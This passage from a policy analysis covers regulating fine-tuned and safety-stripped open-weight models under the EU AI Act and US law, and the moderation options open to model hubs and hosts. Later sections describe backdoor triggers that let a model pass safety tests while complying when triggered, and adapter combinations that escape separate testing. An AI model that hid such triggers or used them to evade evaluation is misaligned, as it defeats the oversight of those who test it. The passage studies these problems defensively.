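| Limit in the Commission's April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | about 69 billion | about 6,900 |

Together, 500,000 fine-tunes of this size would use as much computing as the limit for a single fine-tune. That is more than all the language-model fine-tunes counted on Hugging Face in early 2025. Even with five passes through the data, a fine-tune would use only about three millionths of the computing used to train the original model.

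Oddly, in the second row, a modifier who can't find out how the base model was trained faces a limit about seven times lower than one who can. This rarely matters in practice, since the hospital is far below both limits.

The draft was stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it set the same absolute limit for every ordinary model, regardless of size. It also had a test for modifiers who pushed a model's total compute, including the original training, past 10^25 FLOP. This would have stopped companies from splitting a training run among themselves to avoid the systemic-risk rules. The final rules on modifiers omit this test, though a separate instruction on counting may cover some of the same cases. Under that instruction, the compute used to train existing weights counts towards the cumulative total of any new model built by combining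 or starting from them.

The guidelines apply that instruction to a model's total computing and do not explain how it affects the one-third rule, so the treatment of merges is unclear. Merging the hospital's fine-tune with the Swahili one takes no training, so by one reading it uses almost none of the allowance. By another, the computing used to train both parents counts, which puts the merge over the limit immediately. The lenient reading better fits the Commission's general aim of sparing small modifiers.

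### What a modifier would have to do

A modifier who counts as a provider takes on only some of a provider's usual duties. The European Commission limits the technical documentation to the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training data to the data the modifier used. A modifier who publishes the result under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and usage information, doesn't have to supply the technical documentation. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, but one with reasonable safety restrictions can.

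Models with systemic risk are the exception. Someone who modifies one heavily enough to become its provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. An open-source licence does not remove these duties.

When a model is fine-tuned through a hosted service, it is harder to say who the modifier is. The customer chooses the training data, but the company running the service may hold all the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, but the answer depends on the case. A firm that trains adapters for thousands of customers could therefore legally be the modifier, although no single adapter would come near the limit.

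Many volunteers probably fall outside these rules for another reason. Under the Act, a model is placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune with no business behind it may not meet that definition.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far mainly held technical discussions with companies and expects to fine them only when those discussions fail. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

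### Why the limit is so high

The European Commission did not intend its guidelines to cover ordinary fine-tuning. They draw an analogy with European product rules, under which a product can count as new after an overhaul that changes its original performance, purpose or type, but remains the same product after a smaller change. The Commission expects that a modification using a third of the computing used to train the original model will normally change the model that much. Such a modification will probably also use a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worth having, and the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk.

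The limit is a fraction because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing on a larger model. A fixed limit would treat two people who used the same data differently just because one chose a larger base model. With a fraction, people who modify small models face a lower limit but also use less computing.

On its Q&A page, the European Commission gives a more political reason for the high threshold, saying that it lets most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". The Commission admits in its guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold today. The rule is meant for a future in which modifiers use far more computing power, and the Commission may change it.

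That reasoning is sound for paperwork. The hospital would gain nothing by publishing a copyright policy for its own clinical guidelines. The reasoning also protects the people who gain most from open-weight models, such as speakers of small languages, who would be the first to give up if every adapter needed a legal file. It becomes a problem when regulators use the same number to decide who has to think about safety.

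### What a computing test misses

How much a modification changes a model's behaviour depends little on how much computing it uses. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model to resist relearning medicine, but it caught up with an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used, thousands of times below the one-third limit. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing. Quantization requires no training, yet some of the quantized copies Kadadekar tested refused far fewer requests than the originals.

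Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, report in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the AI Office heard this criticism during its consultation and acknowledged the limitation. They stress that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the question is still whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that view, someone who removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could become its provider after an hour of training. But the Commission's questions-and-answers page describes the one-third limit as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A modifier who reads that page would conclude that removing safeguards this way creates no new duty.

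Hacker and Holweg describe a case in which nobody is obliged to evaluate a modified model or reduce its risks. An organisation fine-tunes one of the most capable models on hate speech, but uses too little computing power to count as a provider, and the original developer has no part in the change.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the computing limit and adding a "consequence scan". The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A modifier whose scan found major risks would become a provider regardless of how much computing they used. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning a car insurance chatbot on skewed customer data might not, because the model could start to discriminate. They considered requiring full testing of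 every fine-tune instead, which would fit the Act's focus on risk better, but they think it would be too much for small companies.

The scan is weak because it relies on the person who modified the model to do it. A hospital would probably do it honestly and learn something useful. Someone who deliberately strips safeguards from models already knows what the scan would find and has no reason to record it. Requiring the scan would still give a regulator grounds to act against that person afterwards, which the one-third rule doesn't.

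Williams and colleagues propose basing a modifier's duties on what the modifier did and knew. A modifier would have duties only if the base model was already regulated and the modifier either had intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in the model's abilities in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power. Those who met the conditions would have to register, then show that the modified model was still safe enough or that they had added protections. A modifier could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards.

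This would cover deliberate stripping of safeguards and leave accidental damage to be handled by guidance, which seems fair to the hospital. Its reach would depend on which base models the law covered. The UK government has said it wants to regulate only the most powerful models, so a law on those lines might miss the many stripped models small enough to run at home. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, since small models add less to that risk, but such a law would do little about fraud or abuse.

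A regulator could also ignore intentions and compare how often the base model and the derivative refuse the same dangerous requests. This test costs little to run, but the pass mark is hard to set because automated judges can mark harmless replies as unsafe, as they did with the single-letter answers. A refusal test also can't detect a model that has learned to reject loan applicants from one district.

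The table shows how the different tests would treat some of the derivatives discussed so far.

| Derivative | More than a third of the computing? | Fewer refusals? | Safeguards knowingly removed? | Made for a harmful purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fine-tune that lost some refusals by accident | no | yes | no | no |
| Safety-stripped version of a large model | no | yes | yes | often unclear |
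| Lender's fine-tune on biased loan decisions | no | probably not | no | no |
| Image adapter made for sexual pictures of a real person | no | not applicable | not necessarily | yes |
| Harmless retraining on more than 5 trillion tokens | yes | perhaps | no | no |

The only derivative over the computing limit is the harmless one. None of the tests covers the lender, but another part of the Act does. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company that uses a general system for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not it changed the model. This is probably the Act's most useful rule for biased derivatives. A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The amendment also lets companies process sensitive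 personal data, with safeguards, where that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A lender often needs such data to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

### American law

California's SB 1047, passed by the legislature in 2024 but never enacted, was the most detailed American attempt to regulate derivatives. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Smaller fine-tunes would have counted as derivatives of the original model, whose developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties.

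SB 1047 therefore combined two of the options that Williams and colleagues compare, regulating the largest modifiers and leaving the original developer answerable for everyone else. A company that published its weights would have had some responsibility for changes made by strangers, and supporters of open models objected strongly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

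California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no comparable rule on derivatives. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model. An outside party that fine-tunes the published weights on 10 million tokens, as the hospital did, uses about one 200-millionth of the law's computing threshold.

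New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Such laws apply to a modifier only if it is itself a large frontier developer. They affect derivatives indirectly, through the tests a large developer chooses to run before it publishes weights.

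Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which is the only time an open-weight model can be blocked effectively. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It is unclear whether this would cover fraud that a modifier intended.

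In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies value these models partly because they can customise them, so a ban would do little unless it covered American fine-tunes of Chinese base models. A contractor would then have to trace its model's origins, sometimes through several modifiers who never recorded them.

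### Rules aimed at harmful purposes

Legislators have moved faster against models made for sexual abuse, where they don't need to measure computing power or predict what a model might do. The Digital Omnibus added a ban to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Mayer Brown, it covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity without their consent. The ban extends to images, video and audio.

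Companies may not put a system on the EU market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. People who use systems professionally may not use them to make this material. The requirement for safety measures matters most for services built on one general model, because their operators could otherwise say that they had made an ordinary picture editor that customers misused.

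The Council, which represents national governments, introduced the ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. Under the final text, altering an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown, so a photographer can correct the lighting in a nude portrait.

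The ban may not cover the adapter file. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which needs further components such as a user interface. A website that sells fake nudes is clearly a system, but a file that depicts one woman and that users load into their own software is harder to classify. The ban may also not cover the person who runs the file at home, since the Act's duties on users apply essentially only to professional users.

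Criminal law can fill part of that gap because it can apply to private individuals and to the model file itself. In February 2025 the UK government announced an offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It put the offence into its Crime and Policing Bill, which was still before Parliament when Williams and colleagues described the offence as applying to models "optimised" to create such material. Under such an offence, prosecutors wouldn't need to show that an adapter had already produced an illegal image, or that its maker had used any particular amount of computing.

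The purpose of an adapter trained on abuse images is usually clear, since nobody collects such images for an innocent fine-tune. Purpose is much harder to prove for a text model with its safeguards removed, because a security tester may want the same model as a thief. Banning all such models would punish legitimate work, but requiring proof of criminal intent would miss most of the people who make them.

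Authorities can also enforce either kind of law only if they can identify and reach the person who broke it. Many people who modify models use pseudonyms and live outside the country whose law they break. The companies that store the files and run the models are easier to find.

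## What model hubs and hosting companies can control

A model hub distributes files. It can see which account uploaded a fine-tune and roughly how often people download it, but not what they do with it afterwards. A hosting company runs models on its own machines, so every question and answer passes through them. One company can do both. Hugging Face, for example, stores files for millions of people and also lets developers run small applications on its site, called Spaces, which visitors use in a web browser.

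### The record that shared serving leaves

A server that runs many fine-tunes on one shared base must identify which adapter each request needs to compute the answer. Mind Lab's *MinT* translates the name in each request into one adapter revision, a frozen snapshot that later training can't alter. A lasting record links the revision to its base model and to the training run that produced it. Mind Lab built this so that engineers could reproduce results and undo bad updates. A host that received a complaint about an answer could use the same record to find the adapter responsible, its owner and its earlier versions.

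MinT hides a new adapter from customers until it has loaded, so a host could also test the adapter for safety during that stage and hold it back if it failed. A company that rents out whole GPUs usually cannot do this, because the customer loads the model. Cheap shared serving may help rarely used harmful variants reach customers, but it also puts them on machines where the host can inspect them.

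A host has to be willing to monitor for misuse, and it has to log which customer used which adapter and when. Logs also create risks, because they can contain confidential text such as the questions nurses ask a hospital's medical fine-tune. A careful host might therefore keep the adapter's name, the customer and the time, and delete the text within days. Hosts can't monitor or log the use of a copy that someone downloads and runs at home.

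### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an annotated copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the company can remove content, block access to it, or "unrank" it, which presumably makes it harder to find. It can also suspend or close accounts. It can act immediately on clear violations and reserves the right to moderate other material, with consent as a core value.

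The policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, and models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or write malicious code. A model stripped of its safeguards may do all of those things on request without having been designed for any of them. Stokel-Walker points out that the hub has to decide when an unrestricted tool counts as an attack tool. The developer of the program that automates the stripping told Stokel-Walker that the process only makes a model answer questions. A researcher whose work underlies the technique admitted to feeling torn.

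In practice the hub seems to rely heavily on how uploaders describe their models. The model it removed in October 2026 was openly advertised for cyberattacks. A month later Stokel-Walker found others advertised the same way, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and kept the rest. A rule based on descriptions is also easy to satisfy, since an uploader can delete a sentence without changing the weights.

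People have long complained that model hubs enforce their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company left up equivalent models of Joe Biden. Hugging Face had cited a licence term and its own rule against impersonation without consent, and the impersonation rule should have covered both men.

Sexual images of real people are a simpler case, because the policy plainly forbids them. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. The file names showed that the adapters were meant for a base model used mainly for pornography, so even a crude search of names would have found them. Hugging Face had removed some similar adapters after press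 investigations in 2025, but most of the uploaders identified in those investigations still seemed to have accounts. Transformer also reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had yet banned distributing such tools, though Britain had passed a law that would do so and had not yet implemented it.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. That promise does not determine which derivatives the hub should refuse. Nvidia profits when there are many derivatives because it sells the hardware they run on, but it also has far more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does. The first motive could make its moderation looser, and the second could make it stricter.

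### Payment companies and the largest image-model hub

The largest hub for image models used to be more permissive. In 2024 an older image generator disappeared from Hugging Face, which denied having taken it down. The model and hundreds of its derivatives stayed on the image hub. A spokesperson for the image hub told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

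404 Media attributes the hub's May 2025 ban on models of real people to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments. If these companies withdraw, a site that sells anything loses its income at once, without a court case or a finding that any particular file is illegal. The pressure achieved what the hub's own narrower rules had not, since users had kept posting paid requests for models of real people after the hub banned such requests.

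Payment processors' demands can also remove artists' lawful work, though. Processors act for commercial reasons, and the affected artists have nobody obvious to appeal to. Processors also have no leverage over people who give models away, such as the volunteers who saved the banned models and moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

Hash matching might have stopped many of those uploads. A hub already hashes every file it stores, and giving a file an innocent name doesn't change its hash. If the image hub had shared the hashes of the models it banned, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies as they arrived. Saving a file in another format would get it past the check, but most people moving thousands of files in batches probably wouldn't bother.

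### When the hub runs the model

Hugging Face can see far more of what happens in its Spaces than of what people do with a downloaded file, because Spaces are applications that run on its site. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked Spaces that edit images. To avoid harming anyone, it used an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven of the Spaces turned the picture into a nude after one simple instruction. In a wider review of almost 500 Spaces, about 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked the instructions or pictures that users submitted.

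AI Forensics also set up decoy Spaces that looked like image editors but produced nothing, and recorded what people asked for. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that the decoys received more than 1,000 prompts and uploads over seven days, though they did not advertise sexual content. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise someone, nearly always a woman. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 in the week, appeared to involve minors. The results suggest that an unfiltered image editor will mostly attract sexual requests, but they do not show how people use Hugging Face in general, since image editors attract particular visitors.

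Officials responded to the findings within days. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan sent the company a list of questions, including how many such tools it had removed and how a victim could report one (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

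Hassan's letter also mentions Hugging Face's reported defence that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. This has some merit, because each Space is a separate program written by an outside developer, so there is no single place where every prompt appears in a standard form. A company that serves adapters through its own software does have such a place. But Hugging Face wouldn't have to cover the whole platform. It could require image-editing Spaces to call a standard filter in order to appear in its rankings. The tools AI Forensics tested were prominent, so a rule for the most popular few dozen would probably reach many users.

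### Access gates and identity checks

Some models on Hugging Face are behind access gates, but the adapters that Transformer found did not even have an age check. With a gate, the hub can see which accounts downloaded the file, though an account can be anonymous and its owner can pass the file on.

Hosts can check more because they bill their customers, so they usually have a payment card or a company name. They can also cut off a customer who breaks the rules. They don't always use these powers. The start-up that sells access to stripped models launched without robust identity checks. It lets customers set their own limits with a moderation layer it provides, SC Media reports. Some security firms value such services, while others prefer to fine-tune their own model.

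Identity checks on hosted access look like a fair compromise for security firms, which can easily prove what they are. They suit other lawful users less well. For example, someone who wants a model that will write about Tibetan independence may have good reason to stay anonymous.

### The cost of testing every fine-tune

A hub could also test what models do, whatever their uploaders write about them. Suppose it wants to check all the language-model fine-tunes on Hugging Face, about 450,000 by the early-2025 count, and that each takes ten minutes on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour:

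450,000 × 10 minutes = 4.5 million minutes = 75,000 GPU-hours

75,000 × $2 = $150,000

At $2 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute test costs about 33 cents per model. At the speed of the 2023 *Punica* tests, ten minutes is enough for about 1,200 answers of 500 tokens each, not counting the time to load the model and judge the answers. Large models would take longer. Adapters could take less time, because the hub could load the base model once and test many adapters in shared batches, as hosts do when serving them. Identical files need only one test, because the hub can store the result under the file's hash. Testing new uploads would add little to the cost. Hugging Face's second million models arrived at about 3,000 a day, and testing that many for ten minutes each would take 500 GPU-hours, or $1,000 a day.

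Mistakes would cost about as much as the computing. Suppose that 1% of the fine-tunes have had their safeguards removed, and that the test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are guesses, chosen to favor the test.

| | Stripped | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes tested | 4,500 | 445,500 | 450,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 4,275 | 8,910 | 13,185 |

Only a third of the flagged models would actually be stripped models, so a hub that deleted every flagged model without review would wrongly remove two for each stripped model it removed. Having a person review every flag would cost about $130,000, assuming 15 minutes per flag at $40 an hour.

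Many of the others would fail because harmless training can weaken refusals too. The hospital's fine-tune might be among them, and the hospital would want to know, but deleting the model would be unreasonable. A hub could publish the result on the model's page, for example that the fine-tune refuses 40% fewer dangerous requests than its base, and remove only models that break a specific rule. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models among the field's open problems, citing the variety of architectures, the constant stream of new uploads and the cost.

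Image adapters need different checks. A hub can't test whether an adapter produces sexual images of a child by generating them, and generating sexual images of a real adult as a test would repeat the abuse. It has to rely on names, tags, sample pictures and the base model the adapter was made for.

Hugging Face already scans model files for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. This protects the person downloading the file from attack, but the scan does not examine the model's answers.

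### Hidden triggers and combinations of adapters

Someone who expects their model to be tested can give it a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, which is a word or pattern that switches the model to different behaviour. The model complies with dangerous requests when the trigger is present, but otherwise refuses them as usual and passes every test. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so a tester with 1,200 questions has no realistic chance of finding it.

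Casper and colleagues warn that models with long supply chains are more exposed to backdoors, because one person at one stage can add a backdoor that everybody downstream receives. The hospital could inherit one even from a base model that it chose carefully. A host has an advantage over a hub because the trigger works only when somebody uses it, and the resulting answer then passes through the host's servers, where an output filter may catch it. The filter checks the answer itself, so it can work even if the host doesn't know that the model has a backdoor.

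Adapters can also be harmless separately and harmful together. If a user loads two at once, the model computes with

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Testing two adapters separately covers W + B₁A₁ and W + B₂A₂ but not W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, the model a user gets by loading both. A language model is not a linear function of its weights, so two changes that are each safe may be unsafe together. Casper and colleagues list merging, which combines models in much the same way, among the modifications known to damage safety. Testing every combination is impractical beyond pairs. At ten minutes per test, the 499,500 pairs in a catalogue of 1,000 adapters would cost about $167,000 to test, and the 166 million groups of three would cost about $55 million. A host could instead test each combination the first time a customer requests it. A hub can't do this because it never learns which files people load together.

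### Tracing where a model came from

A hub that finds a harmful model will want to find its relatives, and most uploaders don't name a base model. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called bit distance that works from the weights alone. It is the average number of bits that differ between the weights of two models:

D = (1/n) × [H(w₁, v₁) + H(w₂, v₂) + … + H(wₙ, vₙ)]

Here w and v are the weights of the two models, n is the number of weights in each model, and H counts the bits that differ in one pair of weights. The weights 0.0500 and 0.0503, compared earlier to explain XOR, differ in two of their 16 bits. If every pair in two models differed by two bits, the bit distance would be 2.

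Unrelated models usually score above 6, because nearly all their bits differ at random. Wang and colleagues compared 311 models from four families and linked pairs that scored below a fixed limit, and the families separated into clear clusters. They set the limit at 4 rather than 6 because sister models from one developer can score much lower than unrelated models. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for example, score about 4. With this limit, the test correctly identified whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time.

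The lower limit will miss some real descendants because, by their own estimate, a fine-tune can differ from its base by as much as 6 bits per weight. The missed models are likely to be the heavily trained ones, whose weights have changed most. If the same error rate held for one decision on each of 450,000 fine-tunes, about 29,000 decisions would be wrong. That is tolerable for saving disk space, where a bad match only means worse compression, but matches this unreliable are a poor basis for closing someone's account.

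Bit distance also requires the two models to have tables of the same shape. Like XOR, it can't match a 4-bit copy with its 16-bit original, and most stripped models on Hugging Face are compressed copies. An adapter contains no base weights, so bit distance can't identify its base. A host, however, always knows which base an adapter belongs to, because it can't run the adapter without the right one.

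Bit distance also doesn't measure behaviour. The hospital's fine-tune and a stripped version of the same base could be equally close to that base. For moderation, the best use of bit distance may be to find near-copies of a model the hub has already judged, whatever their names or locations.

Casper and colleagues describe three approaches to tracing models and find problems with all of them:

- **Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights**, as bit distance does. Charting a whole hub this way could take millions of comparisons. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so merges defeat them, and they don't cover models trained to imitate another model's answers. They also need to become more robust against people who deliberately hide a model's origin.
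- **Watermarks**, which are identifying marks that a developer builds into the weights or the behaviour. Common changes such as quantization, fine-tuning and merging can make current ones undetectable.
- **Proof of training**, a cryptographic record showing that a model went through a particular process, for instance that its developer left certain data out. Producing one for a large model takes far too much computing at present.

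Among the technical reports for 16 widely used or often misused model families, Casper and colleagues found none that mentioned any of these methods.

A hub could identify a fine-tune's parent with less computation by requiring uploaders to name the base model and then checking the claim, which is much easier than searching for an unknown parent. Wang and colleagues' zLLM, which makes that comparison as it compresses a fine-tune, handled 1,430 megabytes a second on one server. At that speed, a 16 GB model takes 11 seconds, and all 3,243 TB of fine-tunes they counted would take about 26 days. An honest uploader would spend a few seconds on the form. The check would expose a false claim when the weights didn't match, but compressed copies and merges would need other checks.

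### Acting on the few large repackagers

10a Labs identified the few large repackagers as the bottleneck in the supply of stripped models, which makes them the obvious place to act. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that variants of the video models behind much sexual deepfake material also spread largely through a small number of sites.

Removing the large repackagers' accounts would also remove whatever else they publish. 10a Labs estimates what share of each account's output consists of stripped models; the rest would be lost too.

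| Repackager | Stripped copies | Share of its output | Other models lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,905 | 80% | about 730 |
| Second-largest (already gone) | 936 | 74% | about 330 |
| Third-largest | 364 | 6% | about 5,700 |

The figures in the last row are inconsistent. 10a Labs also credits that account with more than 26,000 models, and 364 is only 1.4% of 26,000. The percentages may cover only part of each account's output, in which case the losses in the other rows are also too low. Either way, closing the third account would clearly not be worthwhile, because it would remove only 4% of the stripped copies and take thousands of ordinary models away from people who need files small enough for ordinary computers.

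Closing the largest account looks better, since it would also remove only about one other model for every four stripped ones. But the stripped models have lawful users too, and the benefit might be brief. Compressing a model doesn't take rare skill, around a thousand other accounts already do it, and people who now send requests to the largest account could send them elsewhere. To check whether the benefit would last, researchers could list the 936 stripped copies from the second-largest account, which has disappeared, and count how many of the same models other accounts had compressed again six months later.

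Working with the large repackagers might achieve more than banning them. The biggest runs a partly automated service, so one change to its program would affect 36% of all the copies. Hugging Face could let the repackager keep its account only if it follows rules such as carrying over the original's test results and warnings, refusing requests for models that the hub has removed, and deleting its copies when the original is removed. A repackager with thousands of files and a reputation has a reason to agree. This would not stop anyone from stripping a model, but removing an original would also remove most of the convenient copies.

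Strict rules could also push repackagers to another hub. A third of the models without safeguards that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were already on at least one other hub. If the repackagers moved to a hub that removes nothing, researchers would lose track of them and lawful users would have to follow. Determined users would also follow, but casual ones might not, because the evidence from GitHub suggests that developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install.

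That makes the local registry, where many of them get their models, at least as important as Hugging Face. Its operator could stop offering the most widely used family of stripped models by default without deleting anything, and people who specifically wanted it could still download it from Hugging Face.
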